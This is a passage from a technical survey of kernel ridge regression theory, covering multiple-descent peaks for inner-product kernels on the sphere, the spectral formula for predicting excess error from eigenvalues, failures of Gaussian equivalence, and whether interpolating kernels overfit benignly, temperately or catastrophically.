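| 1 | 0.53 | 1.2 | 0.31 | 11.2 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 0.067 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 4.8 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 0.06 |

At the first threshold the error falls. At the second it dips to about 4.5, rises to 4.7 and then falls again. The peak at the third threshold is the most prominent, even though the signal-to-noise ratio is highest there. This kernel has no components above degree 3, so only the tiny explicit penalty limits the variance there.

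### Simulations at small dimension

These limits assume an infinite dimension, and approximations of this kind can converge slowly, as described in the second section. Xiao and colleagues tested the formula where it might fail, with d around 24 and at most about 25,000 training points. They used kernels with degrees 1 to 7, and the weight of each degree was smaller than the last by a constant factor, called the spectral gap. The target had energy 1/k² in degree k, the labels had no noise, and λ was zero.

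One set of experiments used convolutional kernels, which divide each input into patches, compare two inputs patch by patch and average the results. With p patches of dimension d₀, there are p·N(d₀,k) functions of degree k, and Xiao and colleagues proved that the error formula holds with this count in place of N(d,k). They used six patches of dimension 14 and averaged each error over 50 runs. The gap controls the relative ridge, which in turn controls the height of the peaks. The values below are for degree 1.

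| Spectral gap | ζ₁ | V at ψ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 0.032 | 2.3 |
| 128 | 0.008 | 5.2 |

The simulated errors followed the predicted curves closely over several orders of magnitude in n. The error had several clear peaks with gaps of 32 and 128, and fell steadily with gaps of 2 and 8. The limiting formula for a gap of 8 has a slight bump at degree 2, but the simulation doesn't show it because, at this small dimension, error left over from the first threshold is still falling as n approaches the second.

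Xiao and colleagues add up the contributions of every degree to draw one curve through all the thresholds. In the variance factor they replace N(d,k) with the total number of functions up to degree k, because the coefficients below degree k also pick up noise, an effect not included in the limit. For d = 24 and k = 3, the simplest estimate of the threshold, d³/6, is 2,304. The exact count N(24,3) is 2,576, and the total up to degree 3, without the constant function, is 2,899. A peak predicted from the simplest estimate would come about 20% too early. In a separate test at the second peak, the gap between simulation and prediction and the spread between runs both shrank as d increased.

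The same sum gives less pronounced peaks for an ordinary kernel. For e^t with d = 30, label noise adds about 0.57σ² to the error at n = 700, 0.53σ² at n = 1,800 and 0.75σ² at n = 5,425. A practitioner would hardly notice the shallow valley between the second and third peaks. At this dimension, multiple descent is conspicuous only if the kernel's weights fall much more steeply, like those in the simulations with large gaps.

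### Random and fixed targets

The three proofs make different assumptions about the target. Misiakiewicz allows the part of the target below degree k to be any fixed function, but draws the coefficients at degree k and above independently at random, with equal variance within each degree. The result holds with high probability over this draw, for inputs on either the sphere or the hypercube. Xiao and colleagues make a similar assumption, but their result is for the error averaged over targets. Hu and Lu allow a fixed target, but it must depend on a single direction, with the form g(⟨x, u⟩) for a unit vector u, and the inputs must lie on the sphere.

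Randomness removes a real difficulty. For a target with degree-k coefficients β, and with Y now standing for the whole table of degree-k values, the missed energy at degree k is

ζ²βᵀ(YᵀY/N + ζI)⁻²β.

The formula replaces this by the squared length of β times an average over all directions. If β has no preferred direction, the replacement is correct on average. For a fixed β, the proof must rule out that the eigenvectors of YᵀY line up with β in some special way. The Marchenko–Pastur law can't rule this out because it describes only the eigenvalues. Misiakiewicz identifies the result needed as an "isotropic local law" and notes that earlier work had already covered fixed targets for k = 1. For higher degrees, the dependence between entries made such a law hard to prove.

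The simulations suggested that the restriction was unnecessary. Xiao and colleagues tested targets that combined only products of neighbouring coordinates, about d of the N(d,k) terms in each degree k. These targets did not satisfy the paper's assumption, but the formula still predicted the error well for individual targets.

In *An Equivalence Principle for the Spectrum of Random Inner-Product Kernel Matrices*, Lu and Yau (2022) multiplied the difference between each 𝐐ₖ and the identity by √(N(d,k)/n) and found the limiting eigenvalue distribution of a weighted sum of the resulting matrices. The threshold degree contributes a shifted Marchenko–Pastur law. The matrix for each higher degree behaves like a symmetric matrix of independent Gaussian noise, whose eigenvalues form a semicircle between −2 and 2. Although all the matrices come from the same inputs, their sum has the same limiting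 eigenvalue distribution as if they were independent.

For the kernels considered here, undoing the magnification shrinks the Gaussian parts to zero and leaves the familiar multiple of the identity. The theorem also suggests how accurate this approximation is at finite d. For k above the threshold degree, most eigenvalues of 𝐐ₖ should lie within about 2√(n/N(d,k)) of 1. With d = 30 and n = 464, this distance is 0.6 at degree 3.

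*Universality for the global spectrum of random inner-product kernel matrices* (Dubova and Lu, 2023) studies the same question for more general input distributions. Fan and colleagues credit it with showing that the limiting spectrum does not depend on the inputs lying on the sphere. When n grows like a non-integer power of d, the Marchenko–Pastur part disappears and only the semicircle remains.

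These are theorems about eigenvalues, so on their own they do not give the error for a fixed target. Hu and Lu obtained their result by combining Lu and Yau's estimates with the symmetry of the sphere, which let them separate the one direction the target depends on from all the others. The example target with terms in x₁, x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃ is neither random nor a function of one direction, so none of the three 2022 theorems covers it.

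Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024) closed most of this gap in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*. They proved explicit error bounds for any fixed target with finite energy, provided the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions meet certain conditions. Inner-product kernels on the sphere are one of their worked cases. They also tested their predictions on the sphere with d = 24, σ² = 0.1, λ = 0 and spectral gaps of 8, 32 and 128. The average errors over 50 runs at each sample size agreed closely with the predictions, including at the peaks. Fan and colleagues have since proved a local law of the kind Misiakiewicz asked for. It covers many tables with dependent entries, but their worked examples do not include the degree-k polynomials on a sphere.

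## Predicting the error from any spectrum

The single-threshold formulas require a spectrum made of blocks of equal eigenvalues, each block much larger than the last. Inputs on a sphere give such a spectrum, but most data do not. The formulas also require a choice of how the dimension d grows with the sample size n. Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, imagine a statistician with 1,000 data points and 50 variables, who cannot tell whether to treat d as fixed, proportional to n or some power of n. A more general calculation avoids both difficulties by estimating the excess error at a given sample size from any list of eigenvalues.

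### The calculation

Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the kernel's eigenvalues and cᵢ the target's coefficient on the i-th eigenfunction, so that f\* = Σ cᵢeᵢ. The first step is to find the effective ridge ν, the positive number that solves

n − λ/ν = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + ν).

The right side falls as ν increases and the left side never does, so there is at most one solution, and trial and error finds it quickly. The second step is to compute

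D = Σ λᵢ²/(λᵢ + ν)².

The two parts of the excess error are then approximately

variance = σ²D/(n − D)

bias = [Σ cᵢ²ν²/(λᵢ + ν)²] / (1 − D/n).

The ratio λᵢ/(λᵢ + ν) is the fraction of the coefficient cᵢ that the fit recovers on average. It is 91% when the eigenvalue is ten times ν, 50% when it equals ν and 9% when it is a tenth of ν. So the fit mostly learns the functions with eigenvalues well above ν and mostly misses those with eigenvalues well below it.

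This boundary stays above zero even when λ = 0. If ν were zero, the fit would fully recover every function with a positive eigenvalue, and the sum on the right would equal the number of such functions. For most kernels that number is infinite, but n labels cannot determine more than n coefficients, so ν must be positive to bring the sum down to n. The exception is a kernel with p < n such functions, such as the linear kernel once n exceeds d. Then ν tends to zero with λ, D equals p, and the variance is σ²p/(n − p), as in ordinary least squares.

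The built-in ridge also appears in the equation for ν. A function whose eigenvalue λᵢ is far below ν adds about λᵢ/ν to the sum. A tail of such functions whose eigenvalues sum to μ therefore adds about μ/ν, which has the same effect as an explicit ridge of size μ.

For the kernel e^t with d = 30, n = 2,000 and λ = 0, the solution is ν ≈ 0.000103. The table shows what each degree contributes.

| Degree | Functions | Fraction recovered | Sum over the degree | Contribution to D |
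|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 31 | 0.997 | 31 | 31 |
| 2 | 464 | 0.911 | 423 | 385 |
| 3 | 4,930 | 0.231 | 1,141 | 264 |
| 4 | 40,455 | 0.008 | 335 | 3 |
| Above 4 | – | under 0.001 | 70 | under 0.1 |
| Total | – | – | 2,000 | 683 |

The variance is therefore 683σ²/1,317, or 0.52σ². For the earlier target with energies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in degrees 1 to 3, the fit misses an energy of 0.121, and dividing by 1 − 683/2,000 gives a bias of 0.18. Adding separate estimates for the smooth part, the spikes and the shrinkage gave nearly the same values in earlier sections.

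### Why the error feeds back on itself

Cheng and Montanari explain the denominators by describing a simpler problem with the same error. In this problem the statistician observes each coefficient cᵢ directly, with independent Gaussian noise of variance ω²/n, and multiplies the observation by λᵢ/(λᵢ + ν). Adding the squared errors over all coefficients gives

R = M + Dω²/n,

where R is the excess error and M = Σ cᵢ²ν²/(λᵢ + ν)² is the energy lost to shrinkage. The noise level is not σ² but

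ω² = σ² + R.

When the fit estimates one coefficient, its errors in the others act like noise in the labels. Substituting for ω² and solving for R gives (M + σ²D/n)/(1 − D/n), which is the sum of the bias and variance above. In the example with σ² = 0.1, R is 0.23 and ω² is 0.33, so the effective noise is more than three times the label noise.

Cheng and Montanari find it "somewhat surprising" that the original regression behaves like this simpler one. Rearranging the data in the obvious way to get direct observations of the coefficients gives the wrong noise level and does not explain why ν replaces λ.

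### A check on one block

The general calculation should reproduce the height of a single peak. Take N equal eigenvalues μ/N and a tail of much smaller ones, let ζ be the relative ridge, and set n = N. Writing x = Nν/μ for the effective ridge as a multiple of the block's eigenvalue, the equation for ν becomes 1 − ζ/x = 1/(1 + x), or

x² = ζ(1 + x).

Since D = N/(1 + x)², the variance is σ²/(x² + 2x). The relative ridge of e^t at degree 2 is ζ = 0.437, which gives x = 0.915 and a variance of 0.375σ². The fraction of the block's energy remaining in the bias is x/(x + 2) = 0.314. Both values match those from the Marchenko–Pastur law.

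### Derivations from statistical physics

Physicists studying Gaussian processes, a Bayesian relative of kernel regression, had a version of the formula by about 2001, before it was proved. In *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) derived it in two ways for kernel regression with noiseless labels.

The first way adds one training point at a time. A matrix G describes how much uncertainty about the coefficients remains after n points. A new input, with eigenfunction values φ, reduces G by

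GφφᵀG/(λ + φᵀGφ).

The average of this ratio is hard to compute, so Bordelon and colleagues averaged the numerator and denominator separately, which gives G²/(λ + tr G). They then treated n as continuous and solved the resulting differential equation. In the present notation, the solution satisfies nν = λ + tr G, which is the equation for ν. Averaging separately is accurate if φᵀGφ is nearly the same for every new input. The Marchenko–Pastur law requires the same kind of condition on quadratic forms.

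The second derivation used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from physics that computes an average for m copies of a system and then extrapolates to m = 0. Both derivations gave the same result.

The experiments on the sphere used the neural tangent kernel, which describes the training of infinitely wide neural networks. The measured error in each degree k, averaged over 50 runs, followed the predicted curve and began to fall near n = N(d,k). With a Gaussian kernel, Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions and a small λ, the error dropped sharply near n = 20 and n = 210, the numbers of linear and quadratic functions. A larger λ made both drops less sharp. The formula also predicted the error on 8,000 MNIST images, using eigenvalues estimated from those images.

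Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Generalization in Kernel Regression*, added label noise and solved the case of N equal eigenvalues. In a test on 81 Fourier functions, their formula correctly predicted which combinations of ridge and noise produced a second descent. Their formula for the sphere included the built-in ridge, treated unlearned signal as noise and allowed at most one peak at each threshold. It placed the maximum of the variance at n/N = 1 + ζ rather than at 1, two years before the proofs described in the previous section. A longer account, *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021), applied the formula to further kernels and to real datasets.

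### A fixed budget of learning

In *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021), Simon, Dickens and colleagues found a simpler derivation that starts from an exact identity. Suppose the target function f has mean square 1 and the labels are noiseless. They define the learnability of f as the average of f(x)f̂(x) over new inputs. For an eigenfunction, it lies between 0 (nothing learned) and 1. They proved that when λ = 0, the learnabilities of any complete set of orthonormal functions add up to n for every training set.

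The proof is short if the functions are the kernel's eigenfunctions. Write eᵢ(X) for the values of eᵢ on the training inputs. The interpolant of these values is k(x, X)K⁻¹eᵢ(X), and averaging its product with eᵢ(x) gives λᵢ eᵢ(X)ᵀK⁻¹eᵢ(X). Summing over i gives

tr(K⁻¹ Σ λᵢeᵢ(X)eᵢ(X)ᵀ) = tr(K⁻¹K) = n,

because the sum inside the trace is the kernel matrix itself. With a positive ridge, K⁻¹ becomes (K + λI)⁻¹ and the total is less than n.

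So a kernel cannot learn every function well. Raising one eigenvalue can increase the learnability of its eigenfunction, but can only lower that of the others. Choosing a kernel means deciding which functions should receive the n available units of learnability.

To derive the error formula from this identity, Simon and colleagues assumed that the eigenfunction values behave like independent Gaussian variables. Under that assumption, the average learnability of eᵢ is λᵢ/(λᵢ + ν), with the same ν for every function. The identity determines ν, because these fractions must add up to n when λ = 0. Differentiating with respect to the eigenvalues gives the remaining quantities.

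In the same framework, the next training point adds one unit of learnability, which is divided among the functions in proportion to L(1 − L), where L is a function's current learnability. Half-learned functions (L = 1/2) gain the most. In the example with 2,000 points, about 67% of the next unit goes to degree 3, 25% to degree 4, 5% to higher degrees and 3% to degree 2.

The exact identity is enough to prove that some targets are hard to learn, such as the parity function on the hypercube, which is the product of all d coordinates. For odd d and a rotation-invariant kernel, 2^(d−1) functions are at least as learnable as parity, so parity's learnability is at most n/2^(d−1). Simon and colleagues show that the error is at least (1 − n/2^(d−1))². At d = 21, an error below 0.25 therefore requires more than 524,000 training points, a quarter of all possible inputs.

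### Gaps in the spectrum and peaks in the error

Both parts of the error become large when D is close to n. Subtracting D from the equation for ν gives

n − D = λ/ν + Σ Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ), with Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + ν).

Only functions that are partly learned contribute to the sum. If the eigenvalues drop sharply after the n-th, the fit learns the first n functions almost completely and the rest hardly at all. Every term is then close to zero, and without a ridge the error is very large. Simon and colleagues describe this as overconfidence, because the kernel uses all its capacity on the first n functions and leaves none for the others.

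The table compares two spectra at λ = 0. The first has 100 eigenvalues equal to 1, followed by 10,000 equal to 0.00001. In the second, the i-th eigenvalue is 1/i². Each entry is the variance as a multiple of σ², calculated from the formula.

| n | Sharp drop after 100 | Smooth decay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 15.3 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

At n = 100, n − D is about 6 for the first spectrum and 50 for the second. When the eigenvalues decay smoothly, many are always close to ν, so n − D stays near n/2 and no peak forms. By this formula, multiple descent needs a series of drops in the spectrum. The sphere has them because each degree has its own block of equal eigenvalues. *Learning between the peaks* (Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro, 2026) uses these formulas to show that moderately uneven input variances, which break up the blocks, lower the peaks without moving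 them.

Not every rise in the error comes from a gap. Simon and colleagues show that the error on an eigenfunction increases from the very first training point if its eigenvalue is less than

Σ λⱼ²/(2(Σ λⱼ + λ)).

For the kernel e^t at d = 30 and λ = 0, this limit is 0.197, and the linear functions have eigenvalues of 0.034. With one training point, the interpolant is nearly constant, and the error on a linear target rises from 1 to 1.12. Removing the constant term from the kernel lowers the limit to 0.010 and eliminates the initial rise.

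Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Descent*, studied linear regression with a fixed sample, adding features one at a time. They showed that once there are more features than training points, adding a feature with a standard Gaussian distribution can lower the error, and adding one with a suitable three-peaked distribution can raise it. One can therefore choose the number and positions of the error curve's peaks in advance. These curves plot error against the number of features instead of n, and Chen and colleagues say that such complicated curves rarely appear in practice without deliberate construction.

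A formula that uses only the spectrum cannot always predict the average error. With p features, more than p training points and no ridge, the spectral formula gives a variance of σ²p/(n − p), where n is the number of training points, whatever the features' distribution. But Chen and colleagues proved that adding a single feature can raise the average error by any amount. Their feature takes values tightly clustered around −1, 0 and 1. Occasionally all n training values fall in the cluster at 0, and the fitted coefficient then gives a wildly wrong prediction for a new input near 1. With ten training points, this happens in about one in 59,000 training sets, but tightening the clusters makes the resulting error arbitrarily large. The typical error can still be moderate.

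### From heuristic to theorem

Cheng and Montanari proved bounds on the relative error of the formula. This matters when the excess error tends to zero, because an additive bound could then allow an approximation error larger than the excess error. Under favourable conditions on the spectrum and ridge, the relative error is of order 1/n for the variance and 1/√n for the bias, up to logarithmic factors. The bounds also apply when the number of features is infinite.

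The proof for λ = 0 first establishes the result for a small positive λ, then shows that setting λ to zero changes little. This second step works only if the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix is not too close to zero.

Two of Cheng and Montanari's assumptions exclude most kernel problems. The features, after scaling to variance 1, must be independent and sub-Gaussian, or satisfy a similar concentration property. For the target, Σ cᵢ²/λᵢ² must be finite, which is the source condition with s = 2. They suspected that the restriction on the target was an artefact of their proof.

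Misiakiewicz and Saeed removed the restriction on the target and weakened the one on the features. Their proof splits the spectrum into leading eigenfunctions and a tail. It requires certain quadratic forms of the leading eigenfunctions to vary little from one input to the next, and the tail's part of the kernel matrix to be close to a multiple of the identity. Their bound grows with the sixth power of 1/(λ + μ), where λ is the ridge and μ is the weight of the tail. It therefore covers interpolation if the tail has substantial weight, but gives no guarantee for a kernel with neither a tail nor a ridge.

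For inner-product kernels on the sphere, the relative error of the formula is at most of order

√(d^(k−1)/n) + √(n/d^(k+1)),

up to logarithmic factors, where k is the integer closest to γ. The first term comes from the low-degree functions, whose quadratic forms fluctuate, and the second from the high-degree part of the kernel matrix. The bound is tightest at the thresholds, where it is of order d^(−1/2), and weakest halfway between them, where it is of order d^(−1/4). Even without its constants, d^(−1/4) is 0.43 at d = 30 and reaches 0.1 only at d = 10,000. The close agreement in simulations at d = 24 is therefore much better than the theorem guarantees.

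### When features do not behave like Gaussians

The shorter derivations treat the eigenfunction values at a random input as independent Gaussian variables, an assumption known as Gaussian equivalence. This is not literally true, because all the values at an input depend on the same d coordinates, and high-degree polynomials have much heavier tails than a Gaussian. The formula still works on the sphere because the relevant quadratic forms are nearly constant there, which is also why the Marchenko–Pastur law holds there.

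The formula can fail when they are not, as with the earlier example of a function that is large on one input in 10,000 and zero elsewhere. If that function's eigenvalue is far above ν, the formula predicts that the fit learns it almost completely, even though most samples of 2,000 points include no input where the function is large. Misiakiewicz and Saeed point out that it is easy to construct kernels whose test error depends on the particular sample at every n, so no single predicted value can be right for all samples.

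Other work tries to avoid assuming that the features are independent or Gaussian. *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* (2024) extends an analysis of overfitting in a fixed input dimension to sub-Gaussian features that may depend on each other. *On Kernel Eigen-Alignments of KRR* (Liu, Fokoue and colleagues, 2026) makes no assumption about the distribution of the features, but its bound divides by the gaps between eigenvalues, so it is uninformative for the blocks of equal eigenvalues that produce multiple descent.

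Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, found that Gaussian equivalence can fail even for well-behaved inputs. They studied random-feature models with Gaussian inputs, where both n and the number of features are of order d². If the target depends on only a few directions of the input, Gaussian equivalence gives the wrong error whenever the training loss or the test loss is not squared error.

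In their simplest example, the target is (u² − 1)/√2, where u is the input's coordinate in one direction. A ridge fit using all quadratic functions is approximately a multiple of this target plus independent Gaussian noise. The Gaussian model has the correct means and covariances, so it predicts the squared error correctly. But it replaces the target with a Gaussian variable, whose distribution has a different shape. The true target is positive only when |u| > 1, which happens 32% of the time, while a Gaussian variable with mean zero is positive half the time. The model therefore incorrectly predicts how often the fit gets the sign right.

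Wen and colleagues tested this with d = 50 and 1,250 training points, using two targets for which the Gaussian model makes identical predictions. One depended on a single direction, and the other was a polynomial with random coefficients. They trained with either squared loss or hinge loss, a standard loss for classifiers, and measured either squared error or the misclassification rate. The Gaussian predictions were accurate for the random polynomial in all four combinations, but for the single-direction target they were accurate only with squared loss and squared error.

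Their correction keeps the non-Gaussian part of the features along the target's direction and replaces everything else with Gaussian variables. They proved that this hybrid model gives the correct limiting training and test errors for a large class of losses and targets. In this setting, the correction is unnecessary when kernel regression is evaluated by squared error, but necessary when the sign of the same prediction is used to classify inputs.

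## Judging whether the overfitting is benign, tempered or catastrophic

The spectral formula gives the excess error at one sample size. It can also show whether the excess error from fitting noise eventually disappears as the sample grows, with the kernel, input distribution and dimension held fixed. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by the limit of this excess error. Overfitting is benign if the excess error tends to zero, tempered if it tends to a finite positive constant, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. For classification with K equally common classes, catastrophic means an error rate of 1 − 1/K, the same as random guessing.

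Older methods give examples of all three kinds of overfitting. One-nearest-neighbour regression predicts with a single noisy label, so its excess error tends to σ² and its overfitting is tempered. Linear regression with as many parameters as training points is catastrophic. A weighted average of the training labels can be benign if the weights become infinite at zero distance. It then passes through every noisy label and still converges to the true function, even in low dimension. Exact fitting therefore does not by itself prevent convergence, and the doubt is about whether the smallest-norm fit converges.

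The tempered category is wide enough to include a method that always predicts zero, as Medvedev, Vardi and Srebro point out in *Overfitting Behaviour of Gaussian Kernel Ridgeless Regression*. A practitioner therefore needs to know the constant that the risk approaches as well as the category.

### Reading the category from the eigenvalues

With λ = 0 and a fixed spectrum, the effective ridge ν tends to zero as n grows, so the fit eventually learns every eigenfunction. Noise then dominates the excess error, which approaches σ²D/(n − D). The previous section showed that n − D is the sum of Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ), where Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + ν). A steeper spectrum has fewer partly learned eigenfunctions, so this sum is smaller.

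Suppose that λᵢ = i^(−a) for some a > 1. Then Lᵢ = 1/(1 + νi^a). Treating i as continuous and differentiating gives

−i · dL/di = a · L(1 − L).

Now integrate both sides over i. Integration by parts turns the left side into the integral of L, which equals n by the equation for ν. The right side becomes a(n − D). So n − D = n/a, and

variance → σ² · (n − n/a)/(n/a) = (a − 1)σ².

Mallinar and colleagues reached the same result by evaluating two integrals separately. So much cancelled in their proof that they suspected a simpler one existed.

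The same method works for other spectra. The table gives the results, with natural logarithms.

| Eigenvalue λᵢ | Variance for large n | At n = 1,000,000 | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(i log² i) | about σ²/log n | 0.08σ² | Benign |
| i^(−1.1) | 0.1σ² | 0.1σ² | Tempered |
| i^(−2) | σ² | σ² | Tempered |
| i^(−log i) | about (2 log n − 1)σ² | 27σ² | Catastrophic |
| e^(−i/100) | (n/100 − 1)σ² | 9,999σ² | Catastrophic |

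With exponential decay, n − D stays near 100 however large the sample is, so the variance grows in proportion to n. At the other extreme, the eigenvalues 1/(i log² i) fall so slowly that their sum is only just finite. The small eigenvalues together are large enough to act as a built-in ridge at every sample size. But the variance falls slowly, and would still be about 0.05σ² with a billion training points.

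Mallinar and colleagues proved the limits for these types of spectrum, assuming the spectral formula is exact. They conjecture that, in general, overfitting is benign when the eigenvalues decay more slowly than every power law with exponent a > 1, tempered when they follow such a power law, and catastrophic when they decay faster than any power law. They know of no standard kernel in fixed dimension whose eigenvalues decay slowly enough for benign overfitting.

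The eigenvalues of the Laplace kernel fall like i^(−(d+1)/d) for data on a d-dimensional surface, so a = 1 + 1/d and the predicted variance is σ²/d. The neural tangent kernel of a standard ReLU network has the same decay on a sphere. The eigenvalues of a Gaussian kernel with fixed bandwidth fall faster than any power, so the formula predicts catastrophic overfitting.

These predictions assume Gaussian features, as in the previous section. For the Laplace kernel in one dimension, a = 2, so the formula gives σ², whereas the first section's straight-segment approximation gives 2σ²/3. The formula gives the right category, but its constant is 50% too high. Medvedev and colleagues mention other work, including *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum*, which suggests that the formula may also fail for neural tangent kernels in fixed dimension.

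### Experiments with kernels and networks

Mallinar and colleagues first tested the power-law result with 10,000 artificial, independent Gaussian features, which satisfy the Gaussian assumption. They set σ² = 1 and tried several values of a. As n rose to about 1,000, the test error, including the noise in the test labels, approached aσ² as predicted.

They then ran ordinary kernel regression on inputs drawn uniformly from spheres. The labels were pure noise with variance 1, so the true function was zero and any non-zero prediction was an error. Each curve showed the median of 100 runs. With a ridge of 0.1, the Gaussian kernel's error fell towards zero. Without a ridge, the Laplace kernel's error levelled off and the Gaussian kernel's error eventually grew. The height of the Laplace plateau fell roughly like 1/d as the dimension d increased, but the experiment did not show whether it was exactly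 1/d or a smaller multiple of 1/d. In one dimension, the calculation above shows that the multiple is 2/3.

Increasing the dimension also lowered the Gaussian kernel's error at a given n and delayed the error's growth until a larger n. On a 1,000-dimensional sphere, the error had not begun to diverge at a million training points. The categories describe behavior as n goes to infinity, so a kernel in the catastrophic category can be harmless at every sample size used in practice.

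For neural networks, the evidence is purely experimental. Mallinar and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a large image classifier, to tell animals from vehicles in the CIFAR-10 collection after flipping a fraction of the training labels. They plotted the error on clean test images against the fraction flipped, using larger and larger training sets. As the training sets grew, the curves settled on a fixed curve well above zero, whereas benign overfitting would have made them sink towards zero. Across the classification experiments, these curves approached straight lines with a slope of about one, so flipping a further 10% of the training labels added about 10 percentage points to the test error.

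The same thing happened on a much easier problem, where the inputs lay on a sphere in ten dimensions and the correct label was always 1. Three-layer networks trained on up to 360,000 examples, some with flipped labels, still failed to learn this constant.

Stopping training early changed the category of overfitting. On images of the digits 0 and 1 from house numbers, networks stopped at the best point on held-out data approached zero test error as n grew, despite the flipped labels, but the same networks did not when trained until they fitted every label. In a regression version with a constant target of 1 and noise of variance 1, the test error almost reached its minimum early in training. It began to rise once the training error fell below the noise level, which is when a network must start to fit noise.

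### What the theorems cover in fixed dimension

Several theorems avoid the Gaussian-feature assumption, but each covers only certain kernels and inputs. *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* (Rakhlin and Zhai, 2018) proves that the Laplace interpolant's error stays above a positive constant when d is odd and fixed. The theorem assumes inputs in the unit ball with a density bounded above and away from zero, noise that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a smooth target that is not identically zero. With probability at least 1 − O(1/√n), the bound holds for all bandwidths at once, so choosing the bandwidth after seeing the data does not avoid it. Rakhlin and Zhai believed that the restriction to odd d was only technical.

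The proof compares the bandwidth with n^(−1/d), the typical distance between neighbouring inputs. If the bandwidth is much smaller than this, the interpolant falls back to zero between training points and misses most of the target. For every other bandwidth, the interpolant is smooth enough to stay close to each wrong label over a sizeable region.

Buchholz extended the result in 2022 to every fixed dimension and to a wider family of kernels, as Yang (2025) recounts in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*. These are kernels whose norm is equivalent to a Sobolev norm, which measures the size of a function's derivatives up to some order q. Buchholz's theorem requires d/2 < q < 3d/4. The Laplace kernel has q = (d + 1)/2, which lies in this range only when d is at least 3, so neither theorem covers it in two dimensions.

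*On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit, 2022) includes the Gaussian kernel, but with inputs on an evenly spaced grid instead of random ones. The grid wraps around like a circle, or a product of circles when d > 1, and the kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs. The paper proves that the error does not tend to zero for Gaussian, Laplace and Cauchy kernels of any bandwidth, provided the target is non-zero and has a square-integrable first derivative.

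On a regular grid, the error due to noise can be calculated exactly. With N evenly spaced points on a circle, waves of frequency i, i + N, i − N and so on have the same values at every grid point, so the interpolant divides the noise at frequency i among these waves in proportion to the kernel's weights on them. If the shares are w₁, w₂, …, which sum to 1, the noise at that frequency contributes (σ²/N) · Σ wⱼ² to the error. The contributions of all N frequencies add up to at most σ².

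For a Gaussian kernel with fixed bandwidth, nearly all of the noise goes to the lowest frequency in each group, and the total tends to σ². For the Laplace kernel, the formula gives 2σ²/3, the same as for straight segments. A very narrow kernel spreads the noise over many waves, which makes Σ wⱼ² small. But because it also spreads the signal this way and loses most of it, no bandwidth makes the overfitting benign.

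By this calculation, the Gaussian kernel's variance on evenly spaced points never exceeds σ², but in the experiments with random inputs the kernel's error grew with no sign of levelling off. Uneven spacing must therefore contribute to catastrophic overfitting, and a theorem about grids does not cover this effect.

The most general of these results has a slightly weaker conclusion. Li, Zhang and Lin (2023), in *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly*, assume random inputs and eigenvalues that fall like i^(−a). They also require that the eigenfunctions are not too sharply peaked. More precisely, Σ λᵢ^α eᵢ(x)² must be bounded over all inputs x for every α > 1/a. With mild conditions on the continuity of the kernel and the noise, they proved that for any ε > 0 the excess error is at least

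c · σ² · n^(−ε)

once n is large enough, where c is a positive constant. The theorem includes neural tangent kernels on spheres, which the three earlier results do not.

Li and colleagues' proof uses the fact that adding a ridge never increases the variance, so the interpolant's variance is at least that of a fit with a tiny ridge. For such a fit, they could replace averages over the sample with averages over the distribution. The factor n^(−ε) appears because they could not make the ridge quite small enough to reach a constant bound. The bound rules out any rate of the form n^(−c), the kind of rate that a well-chosen ridge achieves. As they note, it does not prove that the error stays away from zero. An error of σ²/log n, for example, would satisfy the bound for every ε and still vanish.

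All four results are lower bounds, so they rule out benign overfitting (or, in Li and colleagues' result, fast convergence) but don't establish whether the overfitting is tempered or catastrophic. None of them applies to the Gaussian kernel with random inputs, where the argument for catastrophic overfitting relies on the spectral formula and experiments.

### Why a smooth interpolant stays wrong near noisy points

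Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, give a geometric proof that makes the obstacle easy to see. Suppose that the norm measures derivatives up to order q. The proof begins by limiting the size of the interpolant's norm. One way to fit the data is to place a separate bump at each training point, with a height equal to the label and a width of about n^(−1/d), so that the bumps do not overlap. A bump of width w has a squared norm of order w^(d−2q), so n such bumps have a total of order

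n · n^((2q−d)/d) = n^(2q/d).

The smallest-norm interpolant can have no larger norm than this.

The proof then uses a Sobolev inequality, which limits how much a function can change over a short distance. Within distance w of a training point, the squared change is at most of order w^(2q−d) times the function's squared norm in a ball around that point. The balls around different points do not overlap, so they have to share the total of n^(2q/d), and an average ball gets n^(2q/d − 1). If w = c·n^(−1/d), the squared change is at most of order

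c^(2q−d) · n^(1 − 2q/d) · n^(2q/d − 1) = c^(2q−d).

The sample size cancels, so if c is small enough, the interpolant stays close to a wrong label throughout a ball of radius c·n^(−1/d) around a typical noisy point. Each ball has volume of order c^d/n, and a fixed fraction of the n training points are both noisy and well separated from the rest, so the total volume where the prediction is wrong does not shrink as n grows.

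The theorem also covers interpolants that only approximately minimise the norm. If the norm is at most m times the smallest possible value, the excess error under squared loss is at least a constant times m^(−2d/(2q−d)). For the Laplace kernel the bound scales as m^(−2d), so doubling m in three dimensions lowers it by a factor of 64. An interpolant with a much larger norm could therefore have an excess error close to zero.

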